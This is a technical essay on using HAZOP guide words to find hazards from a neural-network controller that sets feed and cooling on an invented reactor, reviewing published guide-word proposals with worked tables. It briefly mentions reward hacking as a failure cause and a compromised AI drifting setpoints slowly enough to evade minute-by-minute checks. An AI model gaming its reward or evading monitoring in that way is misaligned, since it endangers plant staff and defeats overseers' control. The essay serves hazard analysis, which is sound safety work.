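The team still has to compare the controller's move with the intended move, not just with the temperature. Closing the valve while the reactor warms may be right if the feed dropped a minute ago and the temperature is about to fall. The operators at Yokkaichi wanted to stop a controller whose surprising moves turned out to be good.

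### Two commands at once

The network outputs the feed and cooling commands together, so "as well as" and "part of" apply to more deviations than they do in a single loop.

Suppose the reactor is at 82 °C and the cooling valve should open from 40% to 47% with the feed unchanged. The network opens the valve correctly but also raises the feed from 10 to 10.8 m³/h. The guide word "as well as" fits this deviation because the network makes an extra move in addition to the intended one. The cause could again lie in the plant's history. On busy days, the plant ran with both a high feed and plenty of cooling, so a network fitted to those records may raise both even when only more cooling is needed. The extra feed adds heat that offsets some of the extra cooling.

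"Part of" is the opposite failure. If raising production requires increasing the feed from 10 to 11 m³/h and opening the cooling valve from 40% to 46%, the network might increase only the feed, perhaps because its reward gave too much weight to production. A clamp can cause the same deviation by itself. If the network commands a feed of 11.8 m³/h and a cooling position of 95%, the clamp reduces the cooling position to 90% but leaves the feed unchanged, so the reactor gets the full heat with only part of the matching cooling.

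For "other than", suppose the plant makes two grades of product. Grade A needs a feed of 10 m³/h and the valve 40% open, while grade B, which gives off less heat, needs 11.5 m³/h and 35%. The network sends grade B's commands during a run of grade A. Both commands are within their clamps, but both push the temperature up, and the product may also be off-specification. The simplest cause is that the network doesn't receive the product grade as an input, so it has to infer the grade from other measurements.

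Primatech distinguishes the two qualitative guide words for process plant. "As well as" means something in addition to what was intended, and "other than" means something instead of it. "More" is suitable only for a change of quantity. The same distinction applies to commands, although every wrong command, even one meant for another grade, is still a number that is too high or too low.

### Time and order

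For "late", suppose the reactor is at 84 °C and warming by 2 °C a minute. The right command, 55% open, arrives three one-minute cycles late, when the reactor has reached 90 °C. The valve should then be 75% open, so the command is also 20 percentage points too low.

If the warming continued at the same rate, the reactor would reach its 95 °C trip two and a half minutes later. It would probably get there sooner, since most reactions speed up as they get hotter.

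A slow network connection could cause this delay in any control system, but a learned controller can also acquire it in training. If developers train the controller on records of human operators who usually took three minutes to react, it will tend to take three minutes too. Time stamps will not reveal the problem, because the controller sends its messages on schedule and the delay is in the content of the commands.

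"Early" can arise when a network learns to respond to a cue. If a rising level in an upstream tank usually preceded an increase in feed, the network may open the cooling valve as soon as the level rises. If the feed then doesn't increase, the reactor cools and unreacted material builds up. But acting early is often desirable, and is partly why model predictive control is popular, so the design intent has to specify how much anticipation is allowed.

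"Before" and "after" cover actions taken in the wrong order. Suppose production goes up, so the cooling should increase before the feed. If the network raises the feed from 10 to 11 m³/h and opens the cooling valve three minutes later, about 50 litres of extra reactant enter without matching cooling. Both commands end at the right values, so a developer who scored only the network's final outputs would miss the mistake.

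Real plants have rules of this kind. Control Global's *Lessons from Texas City*, which reports a talk by MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, gives the example of a reactor in which water must be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst is going in. Plant teams are used to looking for violations. A table of common deviations in the US Department of Energy's process hazard handbook (DOE, 2004) includes "too late" and "too soon" under time, and an omitted step, an extra step and "steps reversed" under sequence.

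### The worked table

The table below collects these cases. It is based on the invented reactor, not a real study. The consequences leave out the independent trip at 95 °C because IEC advises judging a hazard without taking credit for existing safeguards.

| Guide word | Deviation | Cause specific to a learned controller | Consequence | Does the clamp stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (missing) | No cooling command arrives for several minutes | A check rejects measurements unlike the training data, so the network does not run | The valve stays at 40% whatever the temperature does | No, there is no value to limit |
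| No (frozen) | Cooling stays at 40% when 55% is right | The reward penalised valve movement too heavily | The reactor keeps warming | No |
| More | Feed is 11.8 m³/h instead of 10 | The cooling water is warmer than any in the training data | The reaction gives off about 18% more heat | No, the limit is 12 |
| Less | Cooling is 25% instead of 40% | The training data came from a clean jacket | The reactor overheats, and a side reaction may start | No, the limit is 20% |
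| Reverse | Cooling goes from 40% to 33% as the reactor warms to 84 °C | The model used for training had the effect of the valve backwards | The reactor warms faster | Only once the valve reaches 20% |
| As well as | Cooling rises correctly, but feed also rises to 10.8 m³/h | High feed and high cooling went together in the records | Extra heat offsets some of the cooling | No |
| Part of | Feed rises to 11 m³/h, but cooling stays at 40% | The reward gave too much weight to production | The reaction gives off more heat than the jacket removes | No, and a clamp can cause it |
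| Other than | Feed and cooling suit grade B during a run of grade A | The network has no input for the product grade | The reactor warms and the product may be off-specification | No |
| Early | Cooling rises ahead of a feed increase that never comes | The network responds to a cue that usually preceded an increase | The reactor cools and unreacted material builds up | No |
| Late | The command for 84 °C arrives at 90 °C | The network imitates operators who reacted slowly | Cooling is 20 points too low at 90 °C | No |
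| Before (feed) or after (cooling) | Feed rises three minutes ahead of cooling | Training scored only the final values | About 50 litres of reactant enter without matching cooling | No |

The clamp performs poorly partly because the examples use commands inside its limits. Clamps are still worth having because they limit how wrong a command can be, which gives the operators and the trip more time. But a clamp checks one number against two fixed limits, and most of these deviations depend on the temperature, the other command or the previous minute.

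### What a learned controller changes

The table supports the main claim for the standard list, because every case fits one of its words, including several that arise only from training. Some of the words matter less than they did for older controllers, though.

"Reverse" gains the most importance when the controller is learned, because a network that passes every test can still act in the wrong direction under untested conditions. "As well as" and "part of" also matter more, because a single network sets several valves and can get the combination wrong. A missing message is much the same problem as with any other control computer.

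Some guide words change meaning with context. In the reactor example, "more" has to mean a higher value, not the higher data rate in IEC's table for computer systems. For the stages in which developers build a network, Qi and colleagues gave "more" and "less" a third meaning, a larger or smaller amount of data, and redefined "part of" as an incomplete definition or setting. A team that studies both the training and the commands could easily use "less" in two senses, so it should write down which one it means.

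The words also overlap a good deal. A reversed move always leaves the command too high or too low. In the example above, the valve ends up 15 + 7 = 22 points below where it should be, so "reverse" is also "less". The late command is also "less", the command for the wrong grade is "more" for feed and "less" for cooling, and raising the feed before the cooling is "part of" for three minutes. IEC handles this overlap by cross-referencing combinations that mean the same thing. In its introductory worksheet, for a plant that feeds two materials to a reactor, "no" transfer and "less" transfer of the first material can both end in an explosion, and the entry for "less" refers back to the action for "no".

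Guide words that overlap can still prompt different causes, though the overlap would waste time if the words served only to classify errors. "Less cooling" may suggest a dirty jacket. "Reverse" is more likely to make someone ask how the training model represented the valve, and "late" to make them ask whose reactions the network copied. All three deviations leave too little water in the jacket. This is a good reason to keep the full list instead of a shorter one such as SHARD's. It also weakens the argument from completeness, because "more" and "less" already cover every wrong value but would prompt few of these causes by themselves.

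Most of the causes in the table came from knowing how people train networks, not from the guide words. A team of process engineers could apply every guide word faithfully and still write "network error" in every row, much as earlier teams could write "control system fault". The obvious remedy is to include someone who trained the network in the sessions.

A short list of causes would help too. Molloy and McDermid cite three sources of uncertainty in learned models: how well the model fits, the quality of its input data, and use outside its intended scope. They were writing about perception, but a process team could check all three for each deviation without changing the guide words. The dirty jacket and the heatwave both fall under scope. Primatech warns that some practitioners confuse deviations with causes, and several tempting new terms for networks, such as "badly trained", belong in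 the cause column.

### Oscillation and context

Oscillation is an awkward case for the standard words. Suppose the cooling command alternates between 37.5% and 42.5% every minute while the intended value stays at 40%. Each command is within the 3-point tolerance, so no single one is a deviation. But the valve will wear out early because it moves 5 points every minute, which adds up to 7,200 points, or 72 full strokes, a day.

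The standard words do capture larger swings, but misleadingly. If the valve command alternates between 30% and 50% every minute, the team records one row for "more" and another for "less". Both rows look minor because each error is largely cancelled by the next. If the valve stays at each extreme for ten minutes, the temperature has time to follow, and the reactor swings between too hot and too cold. A network can behave this way if its output changes steeply near the setpoint, say from 30% at 79.9 °C to 50% at 80.1 °C. Some analysts would add a word such as "intermittent" to capture this pattern over time, which is where the fault lies.

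A command that is wrong only in context is a more serious difficulty. A feed of 11.8 m³/h may be fine when the cooling valve is 55% open and the jacket water is cold, but dangerous when the valve is 40% open and the water is warm. In her analysis of an accident at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, Leveson makes the general point that a valve may be unsafe only when it interacts with other parts of the plant in a particular way.

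The standard words can still apply when the design intent depends on another quantity, which partly answers the objection to them. In IEC's two-material example, the first material must always be in excess to avoid an explosion, so the design intent is to transfer it faster than the second. "Less" then means less than the second flow requires, rather than less than a fixed number. The feed command in the invented reactor has a similar intent, to supply reactant no faster than the cooling can handle.

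That works for one or two relationships, but a network may read 30 measurements, any of which could change the right command. If each can be low, normal or high, there are 3³⁰ combinations, or about 200 trillion. Even considering only pairs of measurements, each either high or low, gives 1,740 cases before the team applies any guide words. IEC notes that most documented design intents cover only basic functions under normal operating conditions, but a network's worst commands are likely to come in unusual conditions. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that the assumptions about accident causes behind HAZOP are no longer complete.

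## The case for adding guide words

Several groups have decided that the standard list of guide words has gaps when software is learned, and have written new ones to fill them. The proposals come from work on self-driving cars, computer vision, an underwater vehicle and a factory vehicle, and none was written for a controller that sets valves. The reactor examples below therefore illustrate how a word might transfer; the proposers did not try them.

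### The standard words reviewed for perception

Molloy and McDermid, of the University of York, considered whether each of the eleven standard guide words suited perception software, which turns signals from cameras and other sensors into a model of a vehicle's surroundings. The software that steers and brakes has to treat this model as true because it has nothing to check the model against. A hazardous deviation is therefore a significant difference between the model and the real scene.

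The University of York already had SHARD, a shorter list of guide words for software, but Molloy and McDermid thought it implicitly assumed simple data, such as single numbers. A camera image is much richer, so they returned to the full HAZOP list and reinterpreted most of the words.

| Guide word | Reading for perception software |
|---|---|
| No | Misses a relevant element of the scene |
| More | Finds several elements too many |
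| Less | Finds several elements too few |
| As well as | Finds an element that is not there |
| Part of | Misses an element that is there |
| Other than | Puts an object in the wrong class, e.g. a pedestrian as a static object |
| Reverse | Gets the sign of a value wrong, e.g. a pedestrian approaching instead of moving away |
| Early | Identifies an object sooner than necessary, perhaps triggering a needless response |
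| Late | Identifies an object too late for safe behaviour |
| Intermittent | Finds an object in some images but not others, or keeps changing its class |

They dropped "before" and "after" because they were interested in what the model contained, not the order in which the software identified it. That reason does not apply to the reactor, where raising the feed before the cooling is itself a deviation. Their reason for not using SHARD does not apply either, since each of the reactor's commands is a single number.

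Their treatment of "reverse" transfers much better. They accepted that data does not flow backwards from the computer to the sensor, but kept the word to mean a change of sign. In one of their worked rows, the software reports a bend in the road as curving the opposite way, so the car steers in the wrong direction. A network that closes the cooling valve as the reactor warms fails in a very similar way.

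"Reverse" can also produce physically impossible values, such as a negative distance to the car in front. A simple check can reject these. Molloy and McDermid recorded the requirement for this check, though it may seem obvious, because they knew of a medical device that had caused two deaths, at least partly by failing to respond to "impossible" values.

They were less sure that they needed the whole list. "No", "more", "less", "as well as" and "part of" overlap, and they suggested that, with experience, these might reduce to false positives and false negatives. For example, they used the same picture to illustrate both "no" and "part of". It shows a level crossing where the software has missed some pedestrians partly hidden by trees or by another person. They thought "more" and "less" might still be useful for counting errors.

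They also stress that a deviation need not be dangerous. In one of their examples, a Tesla's software mistook a cloud formation for a crossing truck. This was unlikely to matter because the false truck would vanish as the car drove on. In another, the software mistook the moon for an amber traffic light, and a car that slowed down for it could be hit from behind.

### Why "intermittent" got its own entry

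The death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, supports adding "intermittent". The car's software repeatedly reclassified her in the seconds before it identified her as a pedestrian, which it did only 1.2 seconds before impact. Molloy and McDermid label the repeated reclassification "intermittent" and the delayed identification "late".

The reclassification did harm beyond the wrong labels themselves, because Uber's software at the time discarded an object's past trajectory whenever the object's class changed. Each new label therefore removed the evidence that the pedestrian was crossing the road, and at one point the software predicted that she would move along the left-turn lanes instead.

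Molloy and McDermid concede that "intermittent" could count as a special case of "no", but they prefer a separate word because it explicitly encourages a team to consider such cases. In their tables for camera-based lane centring, the separate word led to new consequences but no new causes. The tables list causes under both words for five quantities, such as lane markings and lane curvature. For four of the five, the two lists are the same, and for the fifth, the "intermittent" list is the "no" list with one cause removed. The consequences differ, since a car that loses the lane markings may drift across lanes, while one that keeps losing and finding them drives erratically.

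The invented reactor can fail in a similar way to the Uber car. Suppose again that the network has to infer the product grade. During a run of grade A, the measurements lie near the boundary between the two grades, and the feed command alternates every minute between grade A's 10 m³/h and grade B's 11.5 m³/h.

Suppose also that the plant has an alarm that sounds when the feed setpoint has been above 11 m³/h for five minutes. Engineers often add such delays to prevent nuisance alarms. Here the timer resets every other minute, so the alarm never sounds, even though the feed is too high half the time. A team using "other than" would probably find the confusion between grades. To find the alarm failure, someone has to think about what the surrounding equipment does when a command keeps changing, and "intermittent" is a good prompt for that.

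"Intermittent" needs a definition that also covers small movements within tolerance. For the reactor's cooling valve, it could mean that the command changes direction more than three times in ten minutes, by more than 1 percentage point each time, while the intended command does not. This would catch the earlier case of a valve that alternates between 37.5% and 42.5%.

### More words for time and place

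Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015), in *CV-HAZOP*, had already divided this idea more finely. To find which difficult situations a set of test images should contain, they applied guide words to everything that affects an image, from the light source to the camera and the algorithm. They started with the seven basic words and added others for space and time. "Temporal periodic" covers regular effects, such as a lamp that flickers 50 times a second, and "temporal aperiodic" covers irregular ones, such as one that cuts out at random.

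This distinction would be useful for a valve. If the command swings regularly, the network is probably overreacting to its own effect on the temperature, and the developers would need to retrain it to respond less steeply. If the command jumps irregularly, the cause is more likely a noisy sensor or a loose connection, and the remedy may be to filter the signal or repair the connection. A team that recorded both as "intermittent" could easily stop at the first cause it thought of.

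Zendel and colleagues also include "faster" and "slower", for a step that happens at the wrong speed. Suppose the cooling valve should open from 40% to 55% at 3 points a minute, but the network opens it all at once. After the first minute the valve is 12 points too far open, which "more" already covers. But "faster" may prompt the team to consider limiting how far a command can move in each cycle, which a clamp does not do.

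The most interesting addition for the reactor is "where else", which Zendel and colleagues use for position and direction, for example when light reaches the camera from an unexpected angle. For a command, it could mean that the right number goes to the wrong place. Suppose the developers retrain the network and accidentally swap its two output connections. The feed loop receives 40, which its clamp cuts to 12 m³/h, the highest permitted feed. The cooling valve receives 10, which its clamp raises to 20%, the weakest permitted cooling.

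The network can't correct this swap. Every normal cooling command, from 20 to 90, is too high for the feed clamp, and every normal feed command, from 6 to 12, is too low for the valve clamp. The clamps therefore hold the feed at 12 m³/h and the cooling valve at 20% whatever the network calculates, and both values look steady and within limits on the operator's screen. A team could find this case with "other than", but that guide word covers so much that I would not count on them doing so.

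The other spatial words, such as "in front of" and "behind", have no obvious meaning for a number sent to a valve.

Zendel and colleagues also tested whether the hazards they had found were real, which is unusual for this kind of work. Their 17 guide words and 52 parameters made 884 combinations, and working through them took a year and produced 947 entries. Six experts then judged 289 of these relevant to stereo vision, in which software estimates distance by comparing two images. The group marked where such hazards appeared in three sets of test images and ran six algorithms on the images. For every algorithm and test set, errors were 1.05 to 2.23 times as common in the marked areas as in the images as a whole.

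This is fairly good evidence that a patient team with guide words can find situations where vision software does badly. It is weaker evidence for the added words, because the group did not test whether the seven basic words would have found the same hazards. Some hazards did come from the added words; "spatial periodic", for example, led the team to rows of similar objects, which the algorithms can confuse with one another. But the basic words produced meaningful entries in most places, while the words for time fitted the optics and the surrounding air or water rather poorly.

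### Words for how developers build the network

A wrong command often begins months earlier, in the data or the training. Qi and colleagues wanted guide words for that stage too. Their method, HILLS, studies a learned system at three levels, each with its own nodes:

- The system level covers the user, the hardware and the transmission of data.
- The machine-learning lifecycle level covers the steps of development, such as collecting data, labelling it, choosing the training settings and deploying the model.
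- The inner level covers the network's own layers, or blocks of layers in a large network. In the underwater vehicle, its nodes are feature extraction and object detection.

The division is not entirely consistent, since localisation is a node at the lifecycle level even though it determines the dock's position while the vehicle is moving.

Qi and colleagues use their new meanings of "less", "more" and "part of" at that level. For the reactor, "less" could mean too few records from hot summers, and "part of" could mean a reward that includes production but not temperature.

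They also added five words for the lifecycle and inner levels. "Wrong" means a wrong setting or data value. "Invalid" applies to a value or flow of data, which may conflict with another component. "Incomplete" refers to a data value, "perturbed" to data that an outside attacker has altered, and "incapable" to data that nobody can label. One row from each level shows how the words are used.

| Level | Node | Deviation | Result | Cause | Suggested remedy |
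|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Data transmission | Part of action | The vehicle follows an erratic path | Corrupted sensor data | A camera that copes with its environment |
| Lifecycle | Labelling | Incapable label | The model predicts less accurately | Incomplete data | A sanity check on the labels |
| Inner | Feature extraction | Wrong extracting | "Dying ReLU" | Learning rate set too high | A suitable learning rate |

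The inner-level row concerns the ReLU, a common building block of neural networks that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. The learning rate sets how far each training step changes the weights. If it is too high, a ReLU can end up with a negative input for all the training data, so it always outputs zero and stops learning. A reactor network with many such dead units might respond too crudely to its measurements, but nobody could identify the dead units from a valve command.

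Qi and colleagues call deviations at the two lower levels "latent hazards" because they cannot directly cause an accident. A wrong label does no harm until the trained model produces a wrong output. In an ordinary HAZOP of the reactor, the team would therefore write "wrong label" in the cause column, next to a deviation such as "less cooling".

HILLS also uses guide words to connect the levels. If "no action" appears at the system level and "no localisation" at the lifecycle level, the shared word is a reason to check for a causal link. For a controller, matching words are an unreliable sign of such a link. In the heatwave example, the network had seen too little data from warm weather and sent too high a feed command, so "less" at one level caused "more" at another. Qi and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They call the choice of guide words quite subjective and say that experts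 may use different words for the same cause, in which case their linking method fails.

Their sample tables suggest that the new vocabulary had not settled. Of the 27 rows they print, 13 use "wrong", including five of the six at the inner level. None uses "invalid" or "incomplete" as a deviation. Attacks appear as "attacked" instead of "perturbed", and one row uses "imprecise", which is on neither of their lists. The rows are a selection from a longer analysis, so the full tables may be more consistent. The printed rows also cover only perception, so none concerns a learned command.

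### The HILLS words on the reactor

The guide word "wrong" adds nothing to the standard list when the node is a command. It is even vaguer than "other than" and, like SHARD's "wrong value", does not indicate the direction of the error.

"Incomplete" is a near-duplicate of "part of". If the network sends a new feed command but no new cooling command, either word fits.

"Invalid" is useful because it covers "not a number", a special computer value that typically results from an impossible calculation. A network can output this value if a failed sensor leaves one of its inputs blank. Since it is neither high nor low, it is an exception to the argument that "no", "more" and "less" cover every possible command. It can also get through a clamp. Suppose the clamp's program replaces any feed command above 12 with 12 and any command below 6 with 6. In standard computer arithmetic, "not a number" is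 neither above 12 nor below 6, so the clamp passes it on to the flow loop. The loop's response depends on whether and how its programmers handled the value.

The second half of the definition of "invalid", a conflict with another component, also covers a feed of 12 m³/h with the cooling valve 20% open, the pair of commands that passes both clamps. "As well as" and "part of" can lead a team to this pair, but only if the team thinks in terms of moves that went wrong. "Invalid" applies even if both commands have held those values for an hour.

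The guide word "perturbed" describes an attacker's action rather than a deviation in the controller's output. Suppose an intruder makes the reactor's thermometer read 2 °C low. At 84 °C, the network receives a reading of 82 °C and opens the valve to 47% instead of 55%. The deviation is "less cooling", as it would be with a badly calibrated thermometer. "Perturbed" may still belong somewhere in the study, because no standard guide word prompts a team to consider malice.

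"Incapable" depends on how the developers trained the network. If they trained it to copy operators, some records might lack the operator's valve position, leaving the network nothing to copy. If they used reinforcement learning, there were no labels.

### Words from machine learning's own vocabulary

A more recent list comes from the Science Division of the HSE, the British safety regulator. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) argues that HAZOP and similar methods suit deterministic systems and miss risks specific to AI. The proposal is Chambers's own and not HSE policy.

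His example is a small self-driving vehicle that carries materials and parts between machines in a factory. It is more like the reactor than a pure perception system is, because the AI makes all the steering and speed decisions. The extract he published from a conceptual worksheet has five rows, each with a new guide word.

| Guide word | Parameter | Deviation | Causes listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | Sensor input | The vehicle treats a reflective floor as open space | Glare, sensor calibration drift |
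| Bias amplification | Training data quality | It detects some objects, such as dark ones, less well | Unbalanced or insufficiently diverse training data |
| Overconfidence | Model confidence | It attempts risky manoeuvres near obstacles | Poorly validated confidence scores, no measure of uncertainty |
| Drift | Algorithm state | Its movements become erratic over time | Changed surroundings, concept drift, ageing equipment |
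| Generalisation failure | Feature importance | It responds badly to an unfamiliar arrangement of obstacles | Too few novel scenarios in training, overfitting |

Chambers wants a method that traditional engineers can use alongside AI specialists, and these words would probably help the two groups talk to each other. Given the prompt "generalisation failure", an AI specialist would immediately have something to say about the reactor's cooling water in a heatwave, but might have little to say if the prompt were "part of".

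But the words do not work much like guide words. "More" can combine with flow, temperature, pressure and many other parameters, whereas each of Chambers's words appears with only one. Some also nearly repeat their causes. The causes of "drift" include "concept drift", and those of "generalisation failure" include overfitting, a standard explanation for failing to generalise. Chambers uses "contextual misinterpretation" as a prompt in one table and as a failure mode in another, for a different kind of analysis in the same presentation.

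"Drift" is the strongest of the five guide words for a process plant, where slow change is a familiar problem. Practitioners already use the word for instruments, and the petrochemical industry has piloted a separate keyword study for changes that develop unnoticed at a site over years.

A team reviewing a learned controller needs to specify what is drifting. Suppose deposits build up on the reactor's jacket, so that the valve opening needed to hold 80 °C rises by half a percentage point a month. The network's weights are fixed, so if its other measurements are unchanged, it still commands 40% at 80 °C. After six months the correct opening is 43%, and beyond that the command is outside its 3-point tolerance. If the supplier instead retrains the network every month on new data, the command itself can drift while the plant stays the same. The first case calls for a check on the jacket and the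 second for a comparison between versions of the network. The standard guide word for both is "less", which does not prompt the team to compare this month with last year.

### Describing an output or naming a cause

The new words are easier to judge once a team separates those that describe an output from those that name a cause. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, make a similar distinction for general-purpose AI. They classify distributional shift (meeting data unlike the training data) and reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing what the developers wanted) as general means of causing failures, not as specific failure modes. Similarly, corrosion in a pipe can cause a leak, a blockage or contaminated water, and the team still has to work out which.

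McDermid and colleagues show how much work remains after a team has named the shift. If a self-driving car trained in France goes to Germany, the team has to find out whether the road signs differ, whether similar signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them. The equivalent for the reactor is to get from "the summer was hotter than the training data" to "the feed is 1.8 m³/h too high". McDermid and colleagues describe how best to connect the general classes to particular applications as a research issue.

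A simple test works for most of the words. A word describes an output if someone could recognise the deviation from a record of the commands the controller sent and the commands it should have sent, without knowing how the developers built the controller. The table applies this test to the reactor.

| Proposed word | Example in the reactor | Output or cause? | What it adds for a command |
|---|---|---|---|
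| Intermittent | Commands alternate between two grades | Output | The pattern over time |
| Temporal periodic or aperiodic | The valve swings regularly or jumps at random | Output | A clue to the cause of the flicker |
| Faster or slower | The valve opens in one minute instead of five | Output | A reason to limit the rate of change |
| Where else | The two commands go to each other's destinations | Output | A case that "other than" could easily miss |
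| Invalid | The feed command is "not a number" | Output | A case that "more" and "less" do not cover |
| Wrong | The valve is at 25% instead of 40% | Output | Nothing, and it loses the direction |
| Incomplete | Only one of two commands arrives | Output | Nothing beyond "part of" |
| Drift | The error grows by half a point a month | Output, if defined as a trend | A reason to compare commands over months |
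| Perturbed | An intruder alters the temperature reading | Cause | A prompt to consider attacks |
| Incapable | Operators' records lack the valve position | Cause | Little outside training on labelled records |
| Misinterpretation | The network treats a sensor fault as real cooling | Cause | A prompt to check the inputs |
| Bias amplification | The network favours conditions common in its records | Cause | A prompt to check the data |
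| Overconfidence | The network sends a firm command in unfamiliar conditions | Cause | Little, unless the network reports its confidence |
| Generalisation failure | The cooling water is warmer than in training | Cause | A prompt to check the range of the data |

A guide word that names a cause can lead a team to overlook other causes. A team that starts from "generalisation failure" has already assumed that the network is at fault, and may not notice that a stuck valve or a failed input card would leave the reactor just as short of cooling.

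The cause words can still be useful on a separate checklist that the team goes through after describing each deviation. Chambers's terms and "perturbed" would fit there, along with the three sources of uncertainty that Molloy and McDermid cite.

Zendel and colleagues warn that the time a HAZOP takes is proportional to the number of guide words, and say that avoiding redundant ones is essential. By that estimate, adding all fourteen entries in the table to the standard eleven would more than double the length of the study. Adding only "intermittent", "where else", "invalid" and "drift" would lengthen it by a little over a third. These four seem worth trying on the reactor, although the case for them rests on worked examples. Molloy and McDermid left feedback from experience with their list to future work.

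Some recent guide-word lists apply to things other than a system's outputs. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) has a set for testing whether the people who approve an AI system understand the case for its safety. They get 90 minutes, without automated help, to look for unrecorded weaknesses using "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if". At the reactor, "assumed" might expose a belief that operators will always notice a bad command in time. That would be useful before a plant manager signs off the network, but not for studying a valve position. Menon and Rainer (2025) propose X-HAZOP, a family of guide-word methods for ethical hazards.

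Several of the proposed words are also equivalent to a standard word combined with an unusual parameter. Chambers pairs "overconfidence" with "model confidence", but combining "more" with "model confidence" gives the same deviation. Combining "part of" with "training data" leads to much the same discussion as "bias amplification". The new element in these cases is mostly the parameter, which a team could adopt without learning new guide words.

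## The case for changing the parameters instead

Teams can often add a parameter instead of a new guide word. "Faster", which Zendel and colleagues added to their list, means the same as "more" applied to a rate of change, and their "where else" means "other than" applied to a destination. On this view, the eleven standard words are adequate, and teams miss hazards because they apply them to too few parameters.

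*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* takes this approach to robots. It applies the standard words to five attributes of each message between a person and a robot: its place in the sequence, its timing, its sender and receiver, the condition for sending it, and the values it carries. "More" can then mean that the robot sends a message too often, to too many recipients, or with too high a value. IEC's table for computer systems defines "more" only as a higher data rate, but here the attribute shows which kind the team means. "Other than", applied to the receiver, means that a message goes to the wrong place, as happens when someone swaps the reactor's two outputs.

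### What the 2016 standard allows

The current edition of IEC 61882 is compatible with changing the parameters. It includes a passage on choosing pairs of guide words and parameters in advance, which Primatech lists among the 2016 additions. The passage is meant to save time, but it also lets a study leader draw up a special grid for an unusual node, such as a neural network's commands.

Under another new passage, the team can also apply some of the guide words to attributes outside the node's defined properties, such as access, isolation, control and the work environment. IEC suggests doing this after each node, possibly for the system as a whole, so the extra attributes need not add a full set of rows.

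IEC's examples of the work environment are noise and lighting, so the committee probably had physical equipment in mind. The attributes still transfer quite well to software. These readings for the reactor are illustrative:

- **Isolation, "part of":** the operator switches the network off, but only the feed returns to ordinary control. The network keeps moving the cooling valve.
- **Access, "more":** the supplier's engineers can change the network's weights remotely while it is running the reactor.
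- **Control, "no":** the network has stopped sending commands, but the operator believes it is still in charge.

The idea is older than the 2016 edition. A British defence standard, *HAZOP Studies on Systems Containing Programmable Electronics* (2000), since superseded, had separate sections on attributes, guide words and how to interpret their combinations. *EHAZOP* (2024), a trial analysis of ethical hazards in an assistive robot, applied words such as "more" and "opposite" to the extent of the robot's autonomy. A team could reasonably do the same with other qualities that no instrument measures.

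### Parameters for a command

All eleven guide words apply to the value of a command. Five other parameters seem worth trying on the reactor, each with only two or three guide words.

**Direction of response** is whether a command goes up or down when a measurement changes. Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues (2026) considered something similar in *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis*, which studies a dam's spillway gate that has a conventional controller. They found 18 deviations across five parameters, one of which was the control command. Applying "reverse" to the command gave an inverted direction, so that the gate closes when it should open. They listed a wiring error, a software bug and a configuration mistake as causes.

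Their safeguards would work less well for a network. Two of them, factory testing and checks at commissioning, happen before the controller takes over, and could miss a network that acts in reverse only between 82 and 86 °C. The third, monitoring the gate's position, shows whether the gate moved as commanded, but the command itself may be wrong.

If direction is a separate parameter, an engineer can check it without knowing the correct command. The engineer raises the temperature readings by 1 °C in a simulation, leaves every other input alone, and sees whether the cooling command rises. If, at a feed of 11.5 m³/h, the command falls from 51% at 83 °C to 49% at 84 °C, the deviation is "reverse", whatever the correct command is. The guide word "no" also makes sense for direction, and describes a network whose command does not depend on temperature. Testing temperatures from 75 to 95 °C in steps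 of 0.5 °C, and feed rates from 6 to 12 m³/h in steps of 0.5 m³/h, takes 41 × 13 = 533 checks, which a computer can do in seconds. However, this covers only two inputs, and the network may have 30.

**Rate of change** takes the guide words "more" and "less". Suppose the feed should rise from 8 to 11.5 m³/h over seven minutes, but the network makes the whole change in one. The final value is right, but the cooling has no time to keep up. Frempong-Kore and colleagues recorded rapid opening as a consequence of "more" command, and a rate limit as a safeguard, rather than treating rate as a parameter. This covers "more", but a team that sees the rate only as a safeguard may never ask about "less", where the change is too slow.

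In the reactor, "less" can be a worse deviation than "more". If engineers limit the cooling valve to 3 percentage points a minute, opening it from 40% to 75% in an emergency takes almost 12 minutes. It would be better to limit only how fast the valve can close.

A rate limit also doesn't prevent slow movement. Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, warns that a compromised AI system could move setpoints gradually, through changes that each look plausible. A feed command that rises by 0.02 m³/h every hour goes from 10 m³/h to the clamp's limit of 12 m³/h in 100 hours, and no minute-by-minute check would flag it.

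**Duration** is how long a command stays at one value. Two lists for AI systems include it. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) checks whether a control action is prolonged or stops early, and *From Silos to Systems* (2024) has a similar entry. The first paper analyses data scientists modifying a language model, and neither list is about valves.

Duration overlaps with "late" for a command that the network recalculates every minute, because holding one value too long means sending the next one too late. Duration is still a useful prompt when a command is safe only for a limited time. Suppose a downstream tank has 1 m³ of spare room and empties at 10 m³/h. A feed of 12 m³/h fills it in 30 minutes. If the network has no reading of the tank level and holds that feed for 45 minutes, about half a cubic metre overflows. A team that checked only the value of the feed would find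 it acceptable throughout.

**Ratio to the other command** addresses the pair of commands that passes both clamps. The normal ratio is 10 m³/h of feed to 40% cooling, or 0.25 m³/h per percentage point. A feed of 12 m³/h with the valve 20% open gives 0.6, so a check that kept the ratio below 0.3 would block the pair. Koelemij describes the general problem of actions that are acceptable in isolation but unsafe in combination, though he does not propose a HAZOP parameter for it.

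The right ratio varies with the grade and the cooling water temperature. Grade B needs 11.5 m³/h with the valve 35% open, a ratio of 0.33, so the same check would interfere with its normal production. The limit would also need to be lower when the cooling water is warm. Valve opening is only a rough guide to flow, so a ratio to the measured cooling flow would be better where the plant has a meter.

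**Reported confidence** applies only if the network outputs a confidence figure. The standard word "more" covers Chambers's "overconfidence". Suppose the plant switches to an ordinary PID loop whenever the network's confidence falls below 80%. During a heatwave the network reports 95%, so the plant doesn't switch, even though only 70% of the network's commands are within tolerance. With "less", the plant switches to PID unnecessarily. With "no", the figure is blank, and a program that tests whether a blank is below 80% may well return false.

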